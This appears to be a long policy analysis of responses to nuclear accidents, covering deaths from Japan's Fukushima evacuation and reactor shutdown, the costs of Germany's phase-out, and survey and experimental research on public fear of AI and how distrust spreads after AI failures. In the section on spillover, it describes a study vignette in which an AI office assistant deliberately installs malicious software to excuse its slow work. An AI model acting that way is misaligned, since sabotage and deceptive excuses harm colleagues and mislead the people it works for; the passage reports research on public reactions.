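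Fukushima's total for disaster-related deaths covers the earthquake and tsunami as well as the nuclear accident. Miyagi, the prefecture to the north, had 932 such deaths without an evacuation of nearly the same scale. But 94% of Miyagi's deaths came within six months, while more than half of Fukushima's came later, including 939 after the first year. Four towns near the plant, Tomioka, Namie, Futaba and Okuma, account for about half of Fukushima's total. The nuclear evacuation therefore probably caused most of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths, and the length of the displacement seems to have been a large part of the reason.

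The count is rough. Local governments consider a death only if the family applies for condolence money, as Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) explains. Families must assemble a great deal of paperwork, and no national standard defines which deaths qualify, so many deaths have probably gone uncounted. But a lenient committee might also accept a death that would have happened anyway.

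### Comparing the shutdown with the accident

Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did, though this result depends on which figures one uses. They compare their estimates of deaths from higher prices with a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015. The newspaper's count is lower than the official one, probably because the newspaper tried to include only deaths linked to the nuclear accident.

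| Comparison | Deaths from higher prices, 2011–2014 | Deaths from the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 21 cities, radiation only | 1,280 | 130 |
| 21 cities, radiation and newspaper's evacuation count | 1,280 | 1,362 |
| Whole country, same accident deaths | Over 4,500 | 1,362 |
| Whole country, radiation and all of Fukushima's official deaths | Over 4,500 | 2,480 |
| The same, but with 45% of the price rise due to the shutdown | About 2,000 | 2,480 |

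Higher electricity prices in the 21 cities killed more people than either the evacuation or the radiation did, but not more than the two combined. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* compared the 1,280 deaths from higher prices with only the 1,232 from the evacuation. In a 2020 brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell and colleagues say more carefully that deaths from higher prices probably exceed those from the accident if the estimates apply to the whole country.

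The evacuation deaths could be attributed to the accident or to the second strike. If officials moved people further or for longer than the danger justified, the extra deaths belong to the second strike. But any reactor carries the risk that an accident will force its neighbours to leave, so anyone deciding whether to keep reactors should count a reasonable evacuation as part of the harm of an accident. None of these figures separates the avoidable deaths from the rest.

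A more basic problem is that closing the other reactors could only prevent a future accident, not save anyone from the one that had already happened. Japan had run power reactors for about 45 years and had one accident of this severity. At that rate, the chance of another in four years would be about 9%. If it killed 2,480 people, the expected toll would be about 220 deaths. Japan had fewer reactors in the early decades, so the true rate for the full fleet might be twice as high, which would raise the expected toll to about 440.

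Both figures are well below 2,000 deaths from higher electricity prices, a toll that excludes any deaths from heat or pollution. The shutdown would have been expected to prevent 2,000 deaths only if the chance of another such accident within four years had been about 80%, or about 27% if the next accident could have been three times as deadly. In terms of deaths alone, keeping every undamaged reactor closed for four years was probably a mistake. The estimate excludes the loss of land and homes in another accident, but also the replacement fuel, which cost Japan about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of its national income.

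### What officials could have known

Officials in March 2011 had good reasons to be cautious. Several reactors were melting down, and nobody knew how much radiation would escape or where the wind would carry it. The accident had also shown that those responsible for every plant in Japan had underestimated the danger from tsunamis. Other reactors might have had the same weaknesses, so it was sensible to pause them and check their backup power and sea defences.

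The case for waiting weakened with time. By early 2012, utilities had submitted their first stress test results, and the cost of replacement fuel was obvious. Officials may not have foreseen deaths from higher prices, which economists had not yet studied, but it was well known that heatwaves kill old people and that burning coal is harmful. They could have reopened the safest reactors first and repaired or closed the rest. Under Meyer's definition, caution becomes overreaction when a much cheaper remedy is available, and a shorter shutdown of this kind would have been one. But it would have needed a regulator people trusted, which Japan lacked until late 2012, and that lack was partly responsible for local opposition.

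The evacuation also looks more reasonable at the start than later, though critics say it was too large from the beginning. World Nuclear News quotes Geraldine Thomas, a pathologist at Imperial College London, who said that people had overestimated the local radiation risk, and the nuclear advocate Michael Shellenberger, who blamed a "panicked over-evacuation" for about 2,000 deaths. According to Kharecha and Sato, United Nations studies likewise predicted no widespread health effects apart from the mental harm of displacement and fear.

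These judgements rely on measurements that nobody had in the first days. Radiation doses were also low partly because people had left, so the 130 projected deaths do not show what would have happened if everyone had stayed. The critics have a stronger case about the elderly. Cancers from radiation usually take years to appear, so leaving offered an 85-year-old little benefit and turned out to carry serious risks. Officials could have let more old people shelter where they were until they could move safely, and let them return earlier. Instead, evacuation orders for parts of Tomioka and Namie lasted until 2017, and orders still applied in seven municipalities in March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026).

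Very little of Japan's response to Fukushima was delayed, but undoing it took a long time. The government ordered people to evacuate within days and allowed the country's reactor fleet to close within 14 months. Deaths from displacement, cold and heat began almost immediately.

### The return to nuclear power

The first reactor to pass the new standards, at the Sendai plant on the southern island of Kyushu, restarted in August 2015. By the end of 2017 nuclear power supplied only 3% of Japan's electricity. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and fuel prices rose, the prime minister promised to speed up the restart of nine reactors by that winter and seven more by the following summer. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* notes that the government missed both targets.

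Official policy changed faster than the number of operating reactors. In February 2023 Fumio Kishida's cabinet moved from keeping nuclear power to the "minimum possible" to making "maximum use" of it, as *Promotion or Regulation?* puts it. The government's reasons were energy security, climate change and growing demand for electricity. Japan produces only about 15% of its own energy, and more than 90% of its crude oil comes from the Middle East, so the 2026 war in Iran strengthened the energy security argument.

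By August 2025, utilities had restarted 14 reactors. The regulator had approved four more, including two at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. These were still waiting for local communities to agree, more than 13 years after the cabinet secretary had said that the law did not require their agreement. The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, counted 12 reactors that had closed permanently after the accident and 17 whose owners had not applied to restart them.

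## Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima

Within days of the Fukushima accident, the German government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and they never restarted. The last three closed in 2023. Unlike Japan, which closed its reactors after one of its own plants failed, Germany had no accident of its own, and its plants are not exposed to anything like the tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi. Germany had passed its first law to close the reactors nine years before Fukushima, though critics often present the phase-out as dread turning directly into policy.

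### From the first phase-out law to the last closure

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) traces German opposition to nuclear power back to protests at reactor sites in the 1970s. Chernobyl strengthened this opposition because fallout reached much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took power in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a phase-out, which became law in 2002. According to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste, each plant could generate a fixed amount of electricity before its licence expired. The government expected the last plant to close by 2022.

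Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, formed in 2009, reversed course in late 2010 by extending the plants' lives, so that the last would run into the 2030s. The extension provoked protests, including a human chain of 50,000 people from Stuttgart to a nearby plant, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear power in Germany*.

The extension was months old when the tsunami struck Japan on March 11, 2011. On March 15 the government suspended it until June 15 and took the eight reactors offline. Info Berlin (2011), a French-language newsletter, reports that the government asked its reactor safety commission to check whether all 17 reactors could withstand extreme events, and set up a commission on the ethics of energy supply. About 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests over the following weeks.

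On June 30 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Energy Innovation's *A Tale of Two Countries* puts support in parliament at 85%, with strong majorities in all parties. According to *Nuclear Safety*, a page from the environment ministry (BMUV), the eight idle plants lost their licences as soon as the law took effect. The other nine were to close in stages.

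Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused an energy crisis, and that November the Bundestag let the last three reactors run longer. They closed on April 15, 2023, three and a half months late. By then, both the opposition and the Free Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, were against the closures, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The challenges of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*.

### Was the decision in 2011 a panic?

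Clean Energy Wire quotes the statistician Walter Krämer as saying that popular fear drove the government, although German plants had not become any less safe. He adds that about ten of the 25 cents households paid per kilowatt-hour were "pure panic". Very little of that can have come from closing reactors. In *Exit economics*, Matthes (2012) expected the phase-out to raise wholesale prices by at most €5 per megawatt-hour, or half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Jarvis and colleagues later estimated an increase about a third as large. Krämer's ten cents also include the cost of supporting renewable energy, which Germany had begun to subsidise long before Fukushima.

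The order of events in March 2011 is better evidence for Krämer's view. The government took eight reactors offline and only then asked engineers whether German plants were safe.

Panic is a weaker explanation for the law passed in June, because officials had three and a half months to think and had expert advice. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply (2011) delivered its final report on May 30, with a section on risk and how people perceive it. One member, Ortwin Renn, had helped to write *The Social Amplification of Risk*. An important part of the commission's case for closing the reactors was that safer sources of low-carbon energy were available. Public support also lasted, with 81% of German residents favouring the phase-out in a 2015 survey cited by Jarvis and colleagues. A brief fright would have faded by then, although an availability cascade might not have.

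Matthes, who defends the phase-out, describes the 2011 law as a slightly faster version of the 2002 one, for which the market and the plants' owners had already prepared. Growitsch and Höffler (2019), in *Fukushima and German Energy Policy 2005*, examined ten years of energy policy and found that hardly any trend changed much.

But Merkel's government had abandoned that older plan, and it was very unlikely to have returned to it a few months later without the accident. A later government might have done so. Fukushima therefore probably caused the immediate closures and shortened the operation of the remaining plants by up to a decade, but it did not create the policy of closing them.

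If Germany was mainly carrying out its older plan, the phase-out may have been a delayed response to Chernobyl, which happened 16 years before the 2002 law. This connection is hard to prove, because the Greens were founded partly to oppose nuclear power before Chernobyl, and they might have entered government and demanded a phase-out anyway.

Merkel also had to consider a state election in Baden-Württemberg. Her party lost power there on March 27, 12 days after the moratorium began, and a Green politician went on to lead a German state for the first time. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) says that the government made no cost-benefit assessment but expected the public to welcome the closures. This resembles Maor's finding about leaders who deliberately overreact when they are vulnerable to voters. The moratorium did not keep Merkel's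 party in power in Baden-Württemberg, but the June law removed an issue that was losing it votes.

The reactors' owners opposed the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the companies might have fought it harder if they had not also owned coal plants, which earned more once the reactors closed.

Electoral calculation and fear are hard to separate here, because the politicians were responding to frightened voters. The older phase-out plan made their response much easier, since Merkel could restore a policy her opponents had already written.

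### What replaced the reactors

Germany generated about as much electricity from coal in 2017 as in 2010, while its wind and solar capacity had grown greatly. Defenders of the phase-out can therefore say that renewables replaced the reactors, but the new capacity could have replaced coal instead if the reactors had kept running.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated how much coal Germany would have burned in that case, using hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants. They used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a random part of the data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether demand is above a certain level. They trained the model on about 4.5 million observations to predict how much electricity each plant generates under given conditions. They treated each border connection as another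 power plant so that the model could also predict imports and exports.

They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017. The first run used actual conditions. For the second, they assumed the closed reactors would have run at 80% of capacity on average, and subtracted that output from the demand other plants had to meet. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out. Winters tabulates the results as yearly averages in *The Unintended Consequences*.

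| | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output (terawatt-hours) | 86.2 | 139.4 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 |
| Deaths from power-station pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 |

Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear power. Germany remained a net exporter of electricity, so the extra "imports" in the study are mostly a drop in exports.

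One weakness is that hourly figures for individual plants exist only from 2015, so the model had to estimate which plants ran harder in the years just after the accident. When tested on data not used to fit it, the model explained only 61% of the variation for single hours, but its predictions for whole years explained 93%. The finding that coal and gas replaced much of the lost power seems solid, because a simpler comparison of total output from each fuel in the 12 months before and after March 2011 showed the same.

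### How many people the extra pollution killed

The estimate of deaths is less certain. Jarvis and colleagues multiplied the extra fuel burned at each plant by its emission rates, then applied estimates of the harm from each tonne of pollution, taken largely from *Last Gasp*, a report by the campaign group Europe Beyond Coal. The report covered only about a tenth of the plants in their data, so they gave each of the others the figure for the nearest location it covered. They estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

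As a check, they used readings from air monitors near the plants, counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres. This gave a cost from early deaths of $4.3 billion a year, about half the $8.7 billion from the first method. At the $7.9 million they assigned to each life, that is about 540 deaths a year. The second estimate should be lower because smoke travels much further than 20 kilometres, but a twofold difference is still large.

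*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths in total, or between 400 and 500 a year, by keeping its reactors. It also estimates that this would have avoided emissions equivalent to 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the campaign group WePlanet, prices the extra carbon dioxide at €74 billion. At the €78 per tonne it uses, that is about 950 million tonnes, four times the 2025 paper's estimate. The evidence seems to support a figure of several hundred deaths a year in the 2010s, and 1,100 is possible.

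### Why the estimated cost fell

In their working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the phase-out cost Germany about $12.2 billion a year. Deaths accounted for $8.7 billion, climate damage for $1.8 billion, and the higher cost of running other plants and importing power for $1.6 billion. Illness added $0.2 billion, and avoiding accident risk and waste storage saved about the same amount. In the published version (2022), they gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

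Currency explains a small part of the difference, since $12.2 billion was about €10.8 billion at 2017 exchange rates. The rest probably comes from the data and the assumptions. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says the published study covers two more years, up to 2019, and allows that the phase-out may have sped up investment in renewables. German coal burning fell in those two years, so there was probably less extra pollution.

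Tests in the working paper show how much such choices affect the estimated cost. If the phase-out led Germany to build enough wind and solar power to produce another 30 terawatt-hours a year, the cost falls to $10.4 billion. Valuing a life at $3 million rather than $7.9 million lowers it to $6.4 billion without changing the number of deaths. Both assumptions together would bring it to roughly $5.5 billion, or just under €5 billion, well within the published range. The lower published figures therefore don't necessarily mean that fewer people died than the working paper estimated.

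### How likely an accident would have to be

Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the benefit of the closures to equal their cost. They assumed that without the phase-out the reactors would have closed in the same order but ten years later, with the last closing in 2032. Over the 21 years from 2011, a cost of $12 billion a year comes to about $250 billion. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if the chance of a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany during those 21 years was about one in three.

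To judge whether that is realistic, they cite Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which estimates from past nuclear accidents that the world has a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If German reactors were as dangerous as average, the chance of such an accident there in 21 years was between about 0.4% and 1%. Officials would have had to overestimate that chance by a factor of 30 to 85 for the closures to look worthwhile.

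The gap is smaller at the published costs of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The break-even chance is then about 9% to 25%, so officials would have had to overestimate the risk by a factor of roughly 10 to 65. An accident in Germany might also cost more than Fukushima did, because the country is densely populated and has no ocean to its east where fallout could land. If it cost three times as much, the lowest break-even chance would be about 3%, still three times the highest estimate of the risk.

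The argument is rough because it applies one yearly cost to the whole period, although more reactors closed over time and the power that replaced them became cleaner. But counting only deaths makes the comparison even more one-sided. At 500 deaths a year, pollution would kill about 10,000 people over 21 years. If the chance of an accident were 1%, it would have to kill a million people to make the closures worthwhile, far more than even the high projections for Chernobyl.

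Officials in 2011 did not have this study, but they knew that coal smoke kills people and that Germany's reactors were far from any tsunami zone. They could also have reduced deaths more cheaply by closing coal plants before reactors. By the cost-benefit definition, closing the eight reactors permanently was probably a regulatory overreaction. A short pause for safety checks would be much easier to defend.

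### What defenders of the phase-out reply

One of their arguments is about nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for far longer than any government lasts. Jarvis and colleagues included the cost of storing it in their study, valuing waste and accident risk together at $3 per megawatt-hour of nuclear power. Even at ten times that figure, the benefit of closing the reactors was only $2 billion a year. Closing them also does nothing about the waste they had already produced, and BASE's *One year of nuclear phase-out* (2024) describes how much disposal work remains.

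But the cost of waste depends on how one values the distant future. Engler and von Wehrden (2023), in *The debate on nuclear energy for sustainability*, point out that future generations have no say in decisions they will have to live with. Economists normally discount future costs. At 3% a year, €1 billion of damage in 200 years counts as less than €3 million today. Someone who rejects discounting will give waste much more weight than it has in the study. They should also give more weight to carbon dioxide, which harms people far in the future too.

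Gawel and Strunz defend the phase-out in *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics*, arguing that Germany will do best in the long term by replacing both nuclear power and fossil fuels with renewables. That could be true even if Germany was wrong to close nuclear plants before fossil fuel plants. After Fukushima, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% of electricity to 35%, and the study's test with another 30 terawatt-hours is based on that increase. In that test, the closures still cost $10.4 billion a year. The test can't show whether renewables would have lost political support over several decades if cheap nuclear power had remained available, so it is evidence against this argument only for the 2010s.

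The European Union's cap on emissions is a better objection to part of the estimate. Power stations and factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the cap limits the number of permits. If German coal plants use more of them, the price rises and companies elsewhere in Europe have to emit less. In principle, the closures therefore did not increase Europe's total emissions, but Jarvis and colleagues counted all 36 million tonnes of extra German carbon dioxide a year as damage. However, Europe had a large surplus of permits in the 2010s and has since arranged to cancel some of them, so burning more coal may have raised total emissions. Even if the cap worked perfectly, it would remove only the $1.8 billion for climate damage, because it does not prevent soot from German power stations from harming people nearby.

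Voters may have a right to refuse a risk, and no study of costs can refute that. Clean Energy Wire reports that Steffi Lemke, Germany's environment minister in 2023, said every country had the right to decide whether to use nuclear power on its own territory. Spread over about 82 million people, a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year comes to between €37 and €98 each, and many Germans might gladly have paid that for peace of mind.

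Most of the harm, though, was early deaths among people who breathed the smoke, rather than an expense that everyone shared, and few voters knew they were making that choice. Jarvis and colleagues note that such statistical deaths are much less visible than a meltdown. German voters also could not avoid all the nuclear risk, since seven foreign reactors were still running within 100 kilometres of the border when the last German ones closed. The phase-out was legitimate because voters had the right to decide, but it could still cause more deaths than it prevented.

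### Phase-outs elsewhere in Europe

Italy had closed its reactors after its 1987 referendum, but by 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new ones. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, more than 90% of those who voted in another referendum rejected the plan. The vote shut no working reactors that fossil fuels would have had to replace, so it could do harm only by blocking plants that Italy might have opened years later. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again.

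Switzerland decided in May 2011 not to replace its five reactors, and voters approved a ban on new ones in 2017. The existing reactors could keep running as long as they were safe, and only one has closed since. This gave Swiss voters much of what German voters wanted without a sudden need for coal or gas. In 2025 the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban.

Belgium, like Germany, had passed a phase-out law before Fukushima, in 2003, and its politicians recommitted to it in late 2011. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep two reactors running for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the law. The repeal came too late for five of the seven reactors, which had closed by the end of that year.

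Deschenes notes that South Korea paused its phase-out over concerns about energy security. The invasion of Ukraine seems to have done more to change governments' minds than fading memories of Fukushima, since several reversals came soon after it. Germany responded to the same crisis by keeping its last three reactors running for only three and a half more months. Dismantling has since made those closures much harder to undo than a Swiss or Italian ban, which a parliament can lift without deciding whether to build new reactors.

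## How much dread AI arouses, and whether one failure discredits all AI

Nuclear accidents changed policy far from the damaged reactors because many people already feared nuclear power and took a failure at one plant as a warning about the rest. An AI accident may not have the same effect unless people feel the same way about AI. Surveys clearly show that people worry about AI, but there is much less evidence that they dread it in the psychologists' sense. There is better evidence on whether one failure makes people distrust other AI systems, although it comes from experiments about wrong benefit payments and workplace problems, not disasters.

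### Worry and dread

Worries that AI will take people's jobs or misuse their personal data can lead to strong demands for regulation. But they are not dread, because they don't involve picturing a sudden event that kills thousands of people, and an accident may not affect them the way Chernobyl affected fear of reactors.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings that could settle the question. The ratings cover 1,004 sources of risk, including AI and nuclear energy, on nine scales much like those used in the 1970s. But they wanted to test how well computer models of language could predict such ratings, not to compare AI with nuclear power.

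Their results also cast some doubt on the traditional division of perceived risk into two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. A single dimension accounted for most of the pattern, and it combined dread and deadliness with some of the scales for newness and ignorance. The higher a hazard scored on this dimension, the riskier people thought it was (a correlation of 0.82). So AI might seem dangerous partly because it is new, even to people who don't imagine it killing anyone. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found the two traditional dimensions when 382 people rated 24 hazards, but the dimensions were clear only in the averages and fitted individuals' own ratings less well.

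The scales also suit AI badly. On one of them, people rate whether death from the risk is immediate or delayed. Most people asked about nuclear energy probably think of a meltdown, whereas people asked about AI might think of a faked video, an autonomous weapon or losing their job. An average of their answers about AI would not describe any of these.

The best sign of something like dread is the fear that AI will get out of control, which Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) found among the public in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*. They surveyed 330 Americans who matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and compared their views with those of 100 influential people in AI. The public saw few benefits, while the influential people saw many and talked more about regulation.

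The usual definition of dread risk includes a feeling that nobody is in control, but that feeling does not always accompany the other parts of the definition. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined how Americans saw Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Ratings of dread, deadliness and catastrophe went together for all four, but for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate factor. People may therefore feel that AI is out of control without dreading it as they dread a nuclear meltdown.

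In studies that asked about AI catastrophe, people worried more about other things. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat. The University of Zurich reports that people stayed alert to AI's present harms even after apocalyptic warnings. According to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities, participants worried more about job losses and discrimination than about a threat to humanity. In Britain, polling by the research group Rethink Priorities found substantially less concern about AI risk than about nuclear weapons or climate change, but that comparison did not cover nuclear power stations.

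AI also lacks an accident that everyone remembers. Chernobyl and Fukushima dominate how people picture nuclear power, according to *Whitepaper on understanding public perspectives of nuclear power* (Jensen, 2026), which was written for Singapore as it considers the technology. A similar accident with AI might not arouse the same dread. People already dreaded nuclear power before Three Mile Island, perhaps because they associated it with the atomic bomb, and nobody has shown that the public has a comparable fear of AI.

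### How divided the public is

Worry about AI is very common in the surveys. Rafe and colleagues analysed the answers of 5,255 American adults to a Pew survey in August 2024. Six questions measured how concerned people were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. Three more covered whether they were excited or concerned about AI overall, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. Rafe and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups.

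| Group | Share of adults | Typical level of concern | Say regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 67% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 65% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 44% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No typical answer | Evenly divided views |

None of the nine questions mentioned death or disaster, so "Extreme Alarm" does not necessarily mean dread. Impersonation and the misuse of personal information alarmed this group most, with about 94% extremely concerned about each. The group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious than the other groups did, so some of its members may worry about many things or tend to choose the strongest answer on a form.

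About 55% of adults wanted more regulation, even without counting the ambivalent group (multiplying each group's share by its support in the last column). A majority for stricter rules after an AI accident would therefore not by itself be evidence of a backlash. The extremely concerned were hardly more likely than the very concerned to want more regulation, so an accident that moved millions of people from very to extremely concerned might change how much they cared about regulation more than how many of them wanted it.

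Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be in the most alarmed group, but so were people with more liberal views, and demographic and political factors together explained very little of who was in it. Worried voters therefore did not clearly belong to either party. In Germany, by contrast, the Greens had campaigned against reactors for decades before Fukushima. However, the survey is more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

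### Does using AI make people less afraid of it?

More than a billion people now use AI, and those who ask a chatbot for help every day have plenty of experience of it doing no obvious harm. Daily life gave people no such experience of nuclear power, because most used only the electricity, which was the same whatever had produced it.

She also knows what she would lose if the government banned it. People tend to think that useful technologies are safer. Researchers have found this pattern for many hazards, and Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found it again in 2025. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that how people value AI depends more on the benefits they see in it than on the risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) finds that the public gives risks about half as much weight as benefits.

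A less reassuring result from the first of these studies is that how people valued a development did not depend on how likely they thought it was. This resembles Sunstein's probability neglect, although the chance that an AI application will arrive is not the same as the chance that it will hurt someone.

Daily use may plausibly weaken dread of AI, but the evidence is thin. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) names familiarity as one of the main influences on how people see AI risk, but finds little systematic research on how these views form. A survey that finds less fear among users can't show that using AI reduced it, because frightened people may avoid AI. In 2024, when chatbots were already popular, 72% of American adults were in the two most worried groups.

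People can also worry about AI and still use it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in technology. Those who specialised in AI expressed more concern about its risks when asked directly, but were also more willing to adopt it. The sample was small and came from one American university and its students' contacts, but people similarly drive cars despite knowing that they are dangerous.

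Familiarity with one use of AI may not extend to others. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. The researchers could predict differences between countries from the traits people thought each job required and whether they thought AI could have those traits. Someone who happily uses a chatbot to draft her emails may still object to an AI judge. Drafting emails also doesn't teach her whether AI could help a terrorist make a weapon, a danger much closer to what psychologists mean by a dread risk.

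### Whether people blame all AI for one failure

Dread matters less if people confine it to the system that failed. Researchers use "spillover" to mean the spread of distrust from one failed system or company to others of its kind. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested for spillover in 13 experiments, nearly all about government services, with 3,724 people.

In the first study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people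 who worked or had trained in technology, who read about similar errors.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than people are. In another experiment, they told some participants that each state used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. The gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.9 points to 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference.

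Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the results do not show how much the failure changed anyone's mind. Participants may have trusted algorithms less to begin with. Longoni and colleagues reasonably reply that people with a general dislike of algorithms should have rated them lower even when told how much algorithms vary. But measuring the effect of a failure requires a comparison group that did not read about one.

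*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included such a group. Participants read about an AI or human office assistant. In one version the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally. They rated other assistants the same way in the first experiment, and all AIs and all humans in the second.

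| Who participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One AI's misconduct damaged the reputation of AIs in general. On a scale where higher ratings are worse, it raised the rating of the AI that misbehaved by 2.8 points and the rating of all AIs by 1.1 points, about two-fifths as much.

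The "double standard" in the title is less convincing. When participants judged assistants, the damage to chatbots' reputation was not significantly greater than the damage to humans'. It was greater only when they judged all AIs and all humans, and participants already knew that people sometimes behave badly. Even after the misconduct, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally, so AI had more of a reputation to lose.

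For predicting a backlash, the 1.1-point change matters more than the comparison with humans. It is a large change after a single short story about an office. But participants gave their ratings immediately, and Manoli and colleagues leave to future research whether the effect lasts for weeks or months.

Spillover is sometimes reasonable. If a valve sticks at one plant, it makes sense to worry about every plant with the same valve. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be similar, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. That is a fair point about benefit calculations, but many newer AI products run on the same few underlying models, and a fault in one model could affect every product that uses it. The public is unlikely to know which products share a model. Similarly, Jensen writes that many people do not clearly distinguish old nuclear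 reactor designs from new ones.

Spillover may even cause a small amount of further harm. Participants in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues were less willing to apply for disability benefits or family assistance after reading about an algorithm's errors than after reading about a person's. If people went without money they needed because they distrusted the software, they would be worse off. But the experiments measured only what people said they would do.

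### Less outrage at algorithms

People may expect other algorithms to fail without being angry about it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. The studies were based on a real case at Amazon, which built a program that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

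Bigman and colleagues explain this by motive. People assume that a prejudiced manager dislikes women, but they do not think a program dislikes anyone. This explanation is disputed, including by Bigman. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the finding about outrage.

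Even if that finding is right, spillover could still occur, because people can expect others of the same kind to fail without being outraged at the one that did. People aren't morally outraged when a lift breaks down, but they may still take the stairs the next day. After an AI failure, voters might even want stricter rules for the whole industry but less punishment for the company that caused the harm.

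This probably would not protect a company that had behaved badly. Participants were angrier about a discriminatory algorithm when they learned that men at a company known for sexism had written it. If executives had ignored warnings before an accident, the public would likewise have people with motives to blame. Manoli and colleagues cite Stuart and Kneer, who argue that when an AI's decision turns out badly, people look for someone easier to blame than the AI, such as its creator.

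### What a disaster might do to public opinion

None of these experiments asked people to imagine that an AI system had killed hundreds of people and then measured their support for a ban. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used come closest, but they were warnings about what AI might do, not news that it had happened. Anyone predicting how the public would react to a disaster therefore has to extrapolate from studies of benefit errors, biased hiring and an office assistant that behaved badly.

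Distrust would probably spread beyond the company at fault, at least for a while. Competitors would have good reason to stress how different their systems were, since doing so removed this effect in the experiment on state contractors. The result on human oversight suggests that many people might be satisfied with a rule requiring a person to approve important decisions, a much milder response than closing an industry. But human oversight that reassures people about disability payments may not reassure them after mass deaths, particularly if a person had been overseeing the system that failed.

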